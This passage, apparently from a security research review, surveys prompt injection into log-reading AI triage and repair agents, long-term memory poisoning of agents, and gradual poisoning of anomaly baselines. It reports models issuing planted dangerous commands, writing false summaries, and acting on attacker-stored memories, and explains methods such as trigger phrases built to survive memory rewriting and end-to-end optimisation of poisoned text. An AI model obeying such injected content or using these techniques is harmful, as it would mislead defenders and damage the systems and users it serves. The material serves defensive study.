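Imitated formatting changed 17% of the labels under the plain prompt but corrupted 96% of the summaries. The injected text can influence more in a summary because the model has to decide what to mention and how serious to make it sound, rather than only choose a label.

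If a system asked for both a label and a summary, and the two rates held for the same events, then for at least 79% of attacks the summary would omit the attack or play it down even though the label would not be "harmless". Nobody has tested the two together. If such a system stored the summary as a past case or turned it into a written lesson, the correct label would not prevent a false entry.

Corrupted summaries are also hard to catch automatically. Pandey and Bhujang found an explicit "harmless" label in almost none of them, so searching for such labels would miss nearly all of them. They may have undercounted, since the one corrupted summary they print says that the entry "has been classified as benign". A later classifier that retrieves the summary without the original log can't tell what is missing. Elastic's Pattern Finder, for example, reads earlier AI summaries.

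### Text that resembles an ordinary log entry

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tests agents that read cloud logs to find and repair faults. The benchmark has 42 texts, 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls, across five kinds of record: application logs, error reports, the output of automated software builds, records of account activity, and logs from small cloud functions. Many of the attack texts present a harmful command as the documented fix for an error. Shah ran each text five times on each of eight models, giving 160 attack trials per model for each prompt. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

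The table shows what happened when the prompt invited the model to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless controls | Noticed the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
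| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

Like gpt-4o-mini, these models tended to ignore obvious commands and follow plausible ones. GPT-4o ignored an overt command in all five trials of one text, but in all five trials of another it issued a command that the log attributed to an invented company procedure. Devstral justified a planted command by saying that the logs documented the fix.

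Noticing an injection didn't always protect the model from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 control trials. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often in the control trials as in the attack trials, so its 15.6% rate is weak evidence that the injected text had an effect.

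When Shah told the models to report their findings without making any fixes, the rate for the planted command fell below 2% for every model except Llama, which stayed at 30%. This is encouraging for anyone running a repair agent, but it is much weaker evidence about triage, where the output is the report itself. Shah counted only commands, so a model that repeated the attacker's false explanation in its report would still have passed.

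Pasquini and colleagues measured whether agents accept a false explanation. Their injected text gave a plausible cause for a fault and a harmful remedy, and agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the remedy in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard prompt-injection texts all failed. In about half of those runs the agent identified the log content as malicious, so a crude injection may make an attacker easier to catch.

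The agents also tended to add true details to the false explanation. One looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and included it in its diagnosis. An analyst who checked that detail would find it correct and might trust the rest of the diagnosis.

### Filters and masking

Filters for prompt injection caught almost none of the 32 attack texts in LogJack. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source filter from ProtectAI each caught one, and the ProtectAI filter also flagged a harmless control. Google's Model Armor caught none, and Amazon's filter doesn't inspect this kind of input. According to Shah, all the filters detected the same texts when they appeared without the surrounding log format. Dash and colleagues similarly found that defences against memory poisoning missed more of the attempts that read like ordinary facts.

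Masking worked much better for Pasquini and colleagues. Before the agent goes into use, their tool sends a unique marker through every public input it can find, then searches the logs for it to identify the fields outsiders can fill. The system then replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders before the agent reads them, using the same placeholder whenever the content is the same. None of the attacks the team had tested succeeded against this defence.

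Masking suits their setting because an agent that repairs faults can usually work without a visitor's exact words, but a security classifier often needs them. If an attacker hides a database command in a web address, masking the address would hide the attack along with any injected text. As a compromise, ordinary detection code could read the raw field and give the model only the result, such as the name of the attack pattern that matched. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support a "harmless" judgement. This could help if the system then rejected any such judgement based on a field an outsider can fill.

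### Newer models and larger batches

No published study appears to have repeated Pandey and Bhujang's experiment on a frontier model of 2026. This gap is serious because results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier findings. It predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in classification under the plain prompt, but gpt-4o-mini's actual rate was 0%. False claims of authority might also fail completely on newer models. Shah's tests included two Claude models from early 2026, which resisted best, but the tests measured commands and not verdicts.

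*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later study. It tested three production models on a different benchmark, with attack goals that included hiding an attacker's activity and causing false alarms. Without defences, the injected text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks reduced this to 8.4%. The researchers also split the text across several log entries to get past filters that check one entry at a time, and succeeded in 76.4% of attempts.

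Whether a model follows text injected into a log may depend as much on the amount of surrounding data as on the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models on summarising logs in which a user-agent field contained injected text. The models followed the text in 16.1% of 2,250 runs overall. They did so in 60.4% of runs with one poisoned entry among ten logs, and in none with one among fifty, even though the poisoned entry reached the model every time. These are weak models and one kind of injected text, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. But triage tends to resemble the ten-log case, since a classifier usually gets a few records about one alert.

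Better models and prompts will probably lower these rates, but not to zero. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, because language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). The agency advises reducing the likelihood of an attack and the harm it can do.

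### From a wrong verdict to a stored entry

A wrong verdict causes the defender to miss one event. If the system stores that verdict, the error can affect every later event that matches the entry.

In the backup case, suppose the intruder gives a file a name that reads like a note from the backup team, and each attempt has a 15% chance of getting the alert closed. If the system stores the first closure as a known-good entry that covers later transfers, the intruder needs to succeed only once, and the later files can have ordinary names.

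This is the best case for the attacker, because it assumes that the system always stores the verdict and that the entry always works. Neither Pandey and Bhujang nor Shah measured how often either happens.

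## How untrusted text becomes a stored memory

Studies of AI agents with long-term memory have measured how often injected text ends up in the store and how often it then changes what the agent does. Most of these agents were assistants that read email, documents and web pages, and none was a triage classifier. In both cases, the attack works only if the system writes the attacker's false statement into the store and retrieves it when a later event arrives, and the model then acts on it.

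### Three steps that must all succeed

Let w be the share of attempts that leave the false statement in the store, r the share of those entries that the system retrieves when it matters, and u the share of retrieved entries that the model acts on. Then

overall success = w · r · u.

If, to take invented values, malicious text is stored in 80% of attempts, retrieved in 50% of the cases where it is stored, and used in 60% of the cases where it is retrieved, the attack succeeds in 24% of attempts. It fails at writing in 20% of attempts, at retrieval in 40% and at use in 16%. Perfect writing would raise the success rate to 30% and perfect retrieval would raise it to 48%, so the attacker would gain more by working on retrieval.

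The entry has a 24% chance of helping with a single later theft. Once it is in the store, the chance is 30% for each theft.

How much the later steps protect the defender depends on the form of the entry. If the backup statement becomes a fixed suppression rule, code applies it to every matching alert, so r and u are close to 100% and the attacker only has to get the rule stored. A lesson stored as prose can still fail because the system doesn't retrieve it or because the model notices the missing signature.

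*MemSecBench* (2026) is a benchmark that covers two agents, four memory systems and three language models. It gives separate rates for how often attacks write an entry to memory, how often the written entries are then used, and how often attacks pass every step.

### Four ways into the store

The four write channels that Dash and colleagues identify differ in what starts a write and in who or what decides its content.

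Some agents save a memory when instructed to, and store whatever content the instruction contains without further reasoning. Only the user should be able to give this instruction, but the model can mistake a sentence in a document for one from the user. In one variant, the injected instruction is to save the memory only after the user has given an ordinary "yes" to some question, so the write appears to follow the user's approval. Microsoft's triage agent is less exposed to this, because text in an email can't select the option that makes the agent learn.

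Other agents have a standing policy in their system prompt (the developer's permanent instructions) to save information that seems relevant or important. Any incoming content can then trigger a write if the model judges that it qualifies. Because the policy is vague, an attacker can get text saved without giving an instruction, by supplying something that looks worth keeping, such as a false fact or an invented record of a successful task. To a triage classifier with this policy, a note about where the nightly backups go would look very relevant.

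An agent may also write to memory by summarising a session when it ends or gets too long, which developers call compaction. The summary's content depends on the prompt and on what the model treats as important. These prompts typically don't ask the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. An attacker can exploit this by repeating a claim in different words, since the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, and by making the text long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the model's context. An intruder who fills a log with events has some control over both the repetition and the length.

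Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The agent starts the write itself when it detects that it has found a new method, recovered from an error, received a correction or simply succeeded. It also determines what the procedure contains, and nothing inspects the result before it is saved. An agent that keeps refining its procedures counts every error-free run as confirmation. Suppose injected text led a triage agent to omit the signature check from its procedure for large transfers. The shortened procedure would run without errors every night, so nothing would prompt the agent to restore the check.

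### How often the text is stored and acted on

To measure these attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases in areas such as email, files, web browsing and running scripts. They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the language model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a second model checked the memory store for the attacker's statement or a paraphrase of it. The researchers then made a related request in a new session.

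The attacker's statement reached the store in 50.46% of cases on average, with 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for Hermes. The second metric, which Dash and colleagues call the retrieval success rate, is the share of stored statements that influenced the agent's behaviour in the new session, so it measures use as well as retrieval. It averaged 41.05%, with 17.40% for OpenClaw and 64.70% for Hermes.

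The table gives the writing rate for each type of attack, and the result of multiplying it by the second metric.

| What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and acted on | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct instruction to remember | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| An instruction that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
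| A repeated claim, picked up in a summary | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| A plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| A step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 42.7% |

Hermes stored the attacker's statement about twice as often as OpenClaw, but the full attack succeeded about eight times as often against Hermes. Since the two agents ran the same model, the difference must come from how they handle memory. Hermes has a more permissive storage policy and condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, which is less than a page. It also places its stored memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false entry is always in the model's context. OpenClaw retrieves an entry only when it searches its memory.

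This suggests that a triage system shouldn't load every known-good entry into every decision, even if the store is small enough to allow it. The exact rates deserve little weight, though, because Dash and colleagues tested only one model. For email, web browsing and chat messages, they also gave the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as external data, instead of letting the agent find it with its own tools.

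### Why filters miss a plausible false fact

A plausible false fact contains no command that a prompt-injection filter could detect. Suppose a log contains the sentence "Nightly backups now also go to a second storage provider." This is accurate and useful if the company signed a contract with that provider last week, but an intruder could have written the same sentence. A filter that checks only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases without evidence from outside the text, such as an approved change ticket.

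This is probably why training filters on memory attacks helped so little. Of the four filters Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor did best, catching 67.67% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its detection rate to 61.6% and raised its false alarm rate to 2.67%. Retraining did help PIGuard, a much smaller filter, raising its detection of attacks without recognisable commands from 18.34% to 46.66%, but its false alarm rate also rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. Another filter, DataFilter, flagged a larger share of harmless inputs (53.33%) than of attacks (23%).

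OpenClaw's more cautious design seems to have protected it from false facts better than a filter would have. It stored 8.3% of them, while Hermes stored 64.5%. Even the PromptArmor filter let through more than half of the attacks that contained no recognisable commands.

Torres and colleagues show that such a fact can be ordinary. In their main example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address and later uses it when the user asks to write to that colleague. Across five agents and four language models, the attackers' content reached the store about 98% of the time and took effect about 60% of the time. Torres and colleagues attribute the 98% rate to the lack of any security policy for memory, since current agents tend to keep every interaction.

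### False memories that wait for the right request

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memories, false statements about the user that have no effect until a related request comes up. The attacker controls only a document that the user shares with the assistant. To find wording that works in many documents, they had one language model propose a template and another explain why it failed, and repeated this until the template worked reliably. They then tested the template on 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory.

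When the model itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of attempts to change how the assistant converses and 91.5% of attempts to change what it does with its tools. When a separate program decided what to save, the two rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to poison. Its rates were 64.2% and 6.5% when the model decided, and 13.6% and 5.5% when a separate program did.

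Pulipaka and colleagues placed the false memories in the store themselves so that they could test the later steps even on models that had resisted the writing step. In tasks that involved tools, when a request was related to the false memory, the system retrieved it 94–98% of the time, and the models then did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases. When the request was unrelated, the system retrieved the memory only 13–18% of the time, and the models acted on 6–17% of what it retrieved. The figures for related requests matter more for a triage classifier, because the intruder can choose a later event that resembles the false memory.

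When requests were related and a separate program chose which memories to retrieve, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of cases for memories about conversation and 3.0–66.0% for memories about tool use. The 3.0% figure is almost certainly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because multiplying its three rates gives between 3% and 4%. It acted on 60% of the false memories it retrieved, so nearly all of its protection came from not storing them.

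The surrounding software also strongly affects how much a model stores. GPT-5.5 stored almost everything when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of OpenAI's products, but less when they used the style of Anthropic's or Google's. A security team therefore can't assume that a model that stores little in one product will store as little in another.

### Memory systems that rewrite what they store

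Many memory systems pick out the facts that seem important in incoming text, rewrite them and discard the rest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that this often destroys an attacker's carefully worded text.

Some attacks pair a false statement with a trigger, a short phrase that makes the system retrieve the statement when it appears in a later request. A memory system that selects and rewrites what it stores can break this pair by dropping the trigger because it seems irrelevant, saving it as a separate entry, or rewording it so that it no longer matches. AgentPoison, an attack of this kind, succeeded in 72% of tests on a personal assistant that stored text unchanged. With three memory systems that select and rewrite, its success rate fell to 31%, 2% and 2%.

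Wang and colleagues then designed an attack to survive the rewriting. It joins the trigger and the false statement in one sentence that makes sense only as a whole, so the system tends to keep them together. The trigger also looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, since models usually copy names exactly. A search procedure picks a name that places texts containing it close together, and away from ordinary text, in the numerical space the system uses for retrieval. The attack succeeded in 77–95% of tests across the three memory systems and three kinds of agent. It mostly had little effect on the agents' answers to other questions, so a defender who only checked whether the agent still worked normally would probably not notice it.

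An attacker who poisons a chat assistant's memory still has to get the trigger into a later conversation. This is easy with a triage classifier, because the intruder also writes part of the later log. The trigger can be a program name, which the system has good reason to preserve and the intruder can reuse at any time.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on Hermes, changing only the language model. It succeeded almost every time with several older or less cautious models, in 71% of tests with GPT-5.4, and in 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. But it succeeded in 88% of tests when a separate memory system wrote the entries and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from them. This agrees with the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the sleeper study. A careful model seems to be much better at refusing to save a suspicious statement than at distrusting one already in its memory, so it makes sense to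 use the most careful model available for the write rule, even if a cheaper one handles the alerts. In the Hermes test, the attacker spoke to the agent directly, posing as a user with a preference. An attacker who can only write into a log might succeed less often.

### Optimising the whole sequence

Improving one step of the attack can make another worse. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for four existing attacks on four memory systems. When they added words to make the text easier to retrieve, the false statement was stored in 47.3% of attempts, down from 59.4%. The memory systems also removed some of the added words when they rewrote the text. Retrieval succeeded 93.1% of the time when the researchers put the original text straight into the store, and 77.9% after the system had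 processed it.

Their own attack, PipePoison, treats the sequence as one problem. The attacker sets up local copies of likely agents, fills their memories with ordinary entries and runs a draft text through writing, retrieval and use. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are w, r and u, the procedure calculates a loss for each step:

- writing: 1 − w
- retrieval: w · (1 − r)
- use: w · r · (1 − u)

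If the scores were probabilities, these losses would be the shares of attempts that fail at each step, and together with w · r · u they would add up to 1. The procedure revises the text to fix the step with the largest loss, then tries again. The retrieval loss is multiplied by w, so the procedure doesn't work on retrieving a statement that never reaches the store. The attacker needs no contact with the real target during this process.

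Zang and colleagues tested the finished texts on 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. Each store held 1,000 harmless memories, including the correct answers. The false statement was stored in 76.1% of cases, and the agent acted as the attacker wanted in 73.4%, compared with 0.35% without an attack. The first two rates are close, so a false statement that was stored nearly always had the intended effect. The attack still succeeded 58–74% of the time on software or models that the attacker hadn't simulated.

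The attack's success rate fell from 67–73% to 34–39% when the system retrieved one memory instead of five. It fell from 71–76% to 47–52% when the attacker's text arrived among ten search results instead of alone, probably because less of the text made it into the stored memory. A triage classifier that records a lesson after reading a single alert is closer to the more dangerous case, where the text arrives alone. None of the eight defences that Zang and colleagues tried brought the success rate below 41%, even though the attacker hadn't prepared for any of them.

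Results for the same attack can differ widely between studies. In this test, the attack from *Hidden in Memory* succeeded in 35.7% of cases, below most of the rates that its inventors, Zang and colleagues, report. They had an interest in strong results for their own method, but they also used different tasks and much larger stores.

### Correct entries can crowd out false ones

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared with other users. The attacker asks questions that contain a false premise and some reasoning based on it, and the agent stores its own answers as examples. The attacker then shortens the questions step by step until the stored examples look like normal requests. The paper reported that over 95% of injections succeeded and that, on most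 datasets, over 70% of attacks worked.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about health records. The attacker wanted questions about one patient to return another patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack worked in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent had six correct memories, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

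The agent retrieved the three stored questions that were closest to the new one in spelling. Normal questions and correct memories about the first patient contain only that patient's number. The false memories also contain the second patient's number, which makes them less similar to a normal question, so the agent retrieved the correct ones instead. The rate of successful injection fell from 100% to 26.67% on GPT-4o-mini but stayed near 100% on Llama, so on Llama the correct examples apparently influenced the model's answer more than the false ones did.

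Increasing the number of attack questions from two to four did not significantly change the success rate, but retrieving more memories made the attack effective again. With ten memories retrieved instead of three, the success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% on Llama. Zang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests, so retrieving only a few entries is probably a sensible default.

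Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be even harder in a real hospital, whose memory would hold millions of records. Their experiment is too small to establish this. It used one pair of patients, two small models and a retrieval method based on spelling, while most newer systems compare meanings. Zang and colleagues adapted MINJA to their setting, where the attacker plants text in outside content, and it succeeded in 48.2% of cases even though each store held 1,000 harmless memories. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in 3–14% of cases with Mem0, one of the memory systems that rewrite what they store. The size of the store seems to matter less than whether the system retrieves the correct entries.

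Correct entries are also likely to give a triage system less protection. The correct health records contradicted the false ones because they linked the patient to the right data. But if an intruder plants a false entry about the backup program, the correct entries that compete with it will mostly be about real backups, which are also marked harmless. Semgrep's figures suggest that stores of this kind consist almost entirely of reasons to ignore an alert. Correct entries would help only if some of them recorded when a similar event was an attack or stated what a genuine backup must include.

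### Cases in real products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested three public web interfaces, running 25 attacks on each that had already worked in their experiments. ChatGPT (using GPT-5.4) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22. These are not general success rates, because the researchers selected attacks that had worked before, but they show that attacks developed in a simulation can also work on the real product, even when the model resisted most attacks in the simulation.

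Dash and colleagues cite several earlier cases, including two reported by researchers who were looking for weaknesses. In February 2025, the security researcher Rehberger described how injected text could alter the memory of Google's Gemini by delaying the request to save. Attacks that wait for the user's "yes" use the same idea. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that injected text could poison the long-term memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications.

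In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that people were planting memories in AI assistants for profit, a practice they call "recommendation poisoning". In a hypothetical example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a marketing page causes an assistant to remember that its user prefers a certain brand of drink, and the assistant then favours that brand whenever the user asks for help with shopping.

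## How repeated harmless events can teach a false picture of normal

An attacker can also corrupt a memory store by causing many events that really are harmless and waiting until the system generalises from them. The attacker then does something harmful that fits the same description. Corrupting the store this way requires no false statements or wrong verdicts.

### Correct verdicts that add up to a false entry

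In the backup case, suppose the intruder transfers old public brochures at 02:00 every few nights, under the backup program's name and to an account at the same storage provider. Each transfer raises an alert, and an analyst looks at what left the company and correctly closes the alert as harmless. After 20 such alerts, a write rule that learns from repetition stores an entry marking as harmless any transfer under this name from this server group to this provider between 01:00 and 03:00. The next night, the intruder sends the customer database in a transfer that matches the entry.

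All 20 verdicts were right, but each was about one transfer and its contents, while the entry describes a pattern and omits the contents. A transfer of the database matches the brochure transfers in every field the entry mentions. The 20 transfers would be decent evidence about the next one if they were a random sample of everything that will ever match the pattern. But the intruder chose them and also chooses the next one, so they are almost no evidence.

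Reviewing the old verdicts wouldn't uncover this kind of clean-label poisoning. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, inspecting labels exposes those an attacker has flipped, but not clean-label examples. A reviewer would have to check whether the memory entry covers more than the verdicts support.

If the system keeps a statistical baseline, the intruder doesn't need the system to write an explicit entry, because every event added to the baseline shifts the average a little. One can calculate how much the intruder has to do in this version of the attack.

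### How far an attacker can move an average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that stores the average of n past events. Each event is a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as the size of a transfer. The average is the centre c. The detector accepts a new event x as normal if its distance from c is at most a fixed radius r, and then includes x in the average. The attacker can add events but can't change old ones, and knows the method and the current centre.

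The attacker wants the detector to accept a target that lies outside the radius r. The detector must also accept every event the attacker adds along the way, so each event can be at most r from the centre. The best choice is therefore a point exactly r from the centre, in the direction of the target.

If the detector keeps all its data, the k-th added event is one of n + k points and moves the centre by r/(n + k). After i events, the centre has moved by D radii, where

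D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. Solving for i gives

i ≥ n · (e^D − 1),

so the number of events the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance.

A detector that has to adjust to change can't keep all its past data. In the simplest variant, the number of points stays at n, and each new event replaces one point's worth of the current average. Each event then moves the centre by r/n, so D = i/n, and the attacker needs only n · D events.

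If the detector stores 1,000 points and the target is three radii from the centre, the attacker has to move the centre by two radii, because the detector accepts points within one radius of the centre. That takes about 1,000 · (e² − 1) ≈ 6,390 events if the detector keeps all its data, and 2,000 if it replaces old data in this way.

A baseline built from the most recent events works like a detector that always drops its oldest point. Such a detector is easier to attack than the second one, at least when the attacker supplies all the new data, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent. It deletes the honest points first, and because those lie around the original centre, replacing one moves the average more as the centre drifts away. After 1,000 events, the centre has moved by about (1 + 1/1,000)^1,000 − 1 ≈ 1.72 radii, and it reaches two radii after about 1,160 events.

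Dropping old data can thus reduce the number of events an attack needs to between a third and a fifth, but it makes little difference when the target is close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of web attack against a detector trained on real web requests, and the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. With 1,000 stored points, moving the centre by 0.18 radii takes 198 events if the detector keeps everything and 180 if it keeps a fixed number. In their experiment with 250 stored requests, the attacker never had to overwrite more than 35% of them.

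### The attacker's share of the data

So far, the attacker has supplied every new event. In practice, honest events also arrive and pull the centre back. Suppose each new event comes from the attacker with probability ν, and that the honest events average out to the original centre. If the detector keeps a fixed number of points, an attacker's event moves the centre forward by 1/n radii, and an honest one moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change per event is

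(ν − (1 − ν) · D) / n,

which reaches zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). On average, the centre approaches this limit and never passes it, however many events the attacker adds. The same balance holds for a detector that keeps all its data, although the centre approaches the limit more slowly.

| Attacker's share of new events | Limit on the average shift, in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 |
| 15% | 0.18 |
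| 50% | 1 |
| 67% | 2 |

If the attacker supplies 5% of the new events (ν = 5%), the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii. Random variation adds little, since Kloft and Laskov's variance bound gives a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.024 radii for 1,000 stored points. The attacker can't reach the target three radii away, because that would take more than two thirds of the new events.

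The number of harmless observations behind a baseline is therefore a poor measure of how far to trust it. An attacker who supplies 5% of the events is expected to move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, even over a million events, while an attacker who supplies every event can move it further with 60.

According to the formula, an attacker would have to generate between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic for the web attacks to succeed. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack with the 15.2% threshold, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. They point out that generating so much traffic on a busy website could cost more than the attack is worth.

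This is less reassuring for a triage classifier, whose baselines may be much narrower. Canale's baselines, for example, are separate for each device and job, and an intruder who controls a server can easily generate half of its night-time transfers. Suppose the legitimate backups are all about 100 GB and the radius is 20 GB. If the intruder adds one padded transfer for each legitimate one, the average can approach 120 GB, and the detector will then accept almost 140 GB. A company-wide baseline would dilute the intruder's transfers, but it would also be too coarse to detect many thefts.

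The two-thirds figure also holds only if the detector keeps learning from honest events after it stops accepting them, and many real detectors don't. If a detector learns only from accepted events, the honest 100 GB backups drop out of its data as soon as the average passes 120 GB. The intruder then supplies everything the detector learns from, so a share slightly above one half is enough to reach any target.

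The defender would at least get a warning, because every honest backup would now raise an alert for being unusually small. Kloft and Laskov analyse a safeguard based on this. If the rate of false alarms exceeds a limit α, the system stops learning and goes back to a safe version of the baseline. The limit on the average shift is then

(ν + α · (1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν) · (1 − α)),

or about 0.058 radii for ν = 5% and α = 0.5%. This is almost as good as the limit without rejected events. The safeguard does require someone to establish that the alarms are false, which is the work that the baseline was supposed to save.

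### Detectors that retrain on what they accepted

A detector that learns only from the events it accepts is retraining on its own decisions, which is a normal way to keep up with change. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists periodic retraining on new data among the usual methods for intrusion detectors, along with pseudo-labels, which a model generates when human labels are scarce.

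The experiments closest to the gradual attack are several years old and come from industrial control, where software monitors physical equipment. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for research. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short stretch of sensor readings and reconstructs it. It raised an alarm when the reconstruction differed too much from the readings, and it retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify a sensor. In a typical attack, a sensor reports that a full tank is nearly empty, so the pumps keep filling it. To prepare for this, the attacker moved the reported values towards the planned false reading in small steps, letting the detector retrain after each one.

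Kravchik and Shabtai tried this with ten of the recorded attacks and couldn't hide any of them at full size. When they made the false readings less extreme, they got four attacks past the detector. Giving the detector two more related sensors prevented the poisoning for three of these. The fourth attack had stayed below the alarm threshold even without poisoning, and the poisoning failed when the threshold was stricter.

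The failures happened partly because many of the false readings were far outside the normal range. In one attack, the reading reached 1.8, while the highest normal value was 1. The detector also couldn't learn to accept a large anomaly without raising alarms on normal readings. With artificial signals, the attacker sometimes needed more poisoned samples than the detector had original training samples.

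A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, found nearly the opposite when they tested seven of the same ten attacks with a similar detector. When the detector examined two time steps at once, the attacker hid all seven, using at most 11 poisoned samples each. When it examined 30 time steps, the attacker still hid six, using up to 39 samples. The effort was somewhat greater than these counts suggest, because each sample had to cover at least one full cycle of the signal.

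The difference probably comes from how the researchers represented the attacks. The recordings don't contain the true sensor values during an attack, so the later study simulated the attacks by altering normal recordings. This may have kept the false readings closer to the normal range. For two of the attacks, poisoning worked even though the later detector used the same four sensors that had prevented it in 2020, so adding sensors is not a dependable defence.

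Kravchik and colleagues found that a stricter alarm threshold and longer stretches of data made poisoning harder. Running two detectors in parallel, one on short stretches and one on long ones, also helped. In a test with artificial signals, an attack that took eight samples against the first detector alone and five against the second alone took 62 against both together.

Kravchik and Shabtai thought their detector was robust partly because physical laws relate a plant's readings to each other. For example, a false water level conflicts with the measured flow into the tank. Log fields constrain each other much less, since an intruder can combine any program name with any hour and any file size. The failed attacks in 2020 are therefore weak evidence that a baseline of logged events would resist the same attack.

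### More recent tests

The closest recent successor also uses SWaT but does not poison the data gradually. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on normal data mixed with real attack records, which numbered between 1% and 10% of the normal records. They measured the effect by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct.

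| Detector | F1 with clean data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-based (compares directions to 10 neighbours) | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Local density (compares density with 20 neighbours) | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours (distance to the fifth-nearest point) | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Neural network for sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Support vector machine (one boundary around the data) | 0.814 | 0.068 |
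| Principal components (a few overall directions) | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest (random splits of the data) | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The detectors that did best on clean data were often the easiest to corrupt. With the 1% mixture, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.848 to about 0.335. The isolation forest was unaffected, but it missed 42% of the attacks even with clean data.

These results limit what one can conclude from the mathematics of averages. A few stored attacks hardly move an average over all the data, but they can be the nearest neighbours of the next attack and make it look normal. A classifier that retrieves similar past cases has the same weakness, so the attacker's share of the whole memory matters less than their share of the cases it retrieves for a particular alert.

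Ozbek and colleagues probably overestimate the damage from mixing a small share of attack records into the training data. They split the data at random for most of the detectors, so the inserted records could come from the same attacks as the test records, only seconds apart. They also entered the attack records as normal, so the experiment tests the effect of wrong labels, which an intruder who only causes harmless events can't introduce directly.

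A drift detector, a program that raises an alarm when data or error rates change over time, may not notice a baseline being poisoned. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports that, in a continually trained classifier for networks of connected devices, no alarms coincided with poisoned samples when the attack flipped labels. When the attack added noise, one of 24 alarms did, in one setting with a poisoning rate of 0.4. Neither attack was gradual, and a gradual attack would presumably be even harder to notice, because retraining is supposed to accommodate slow change.

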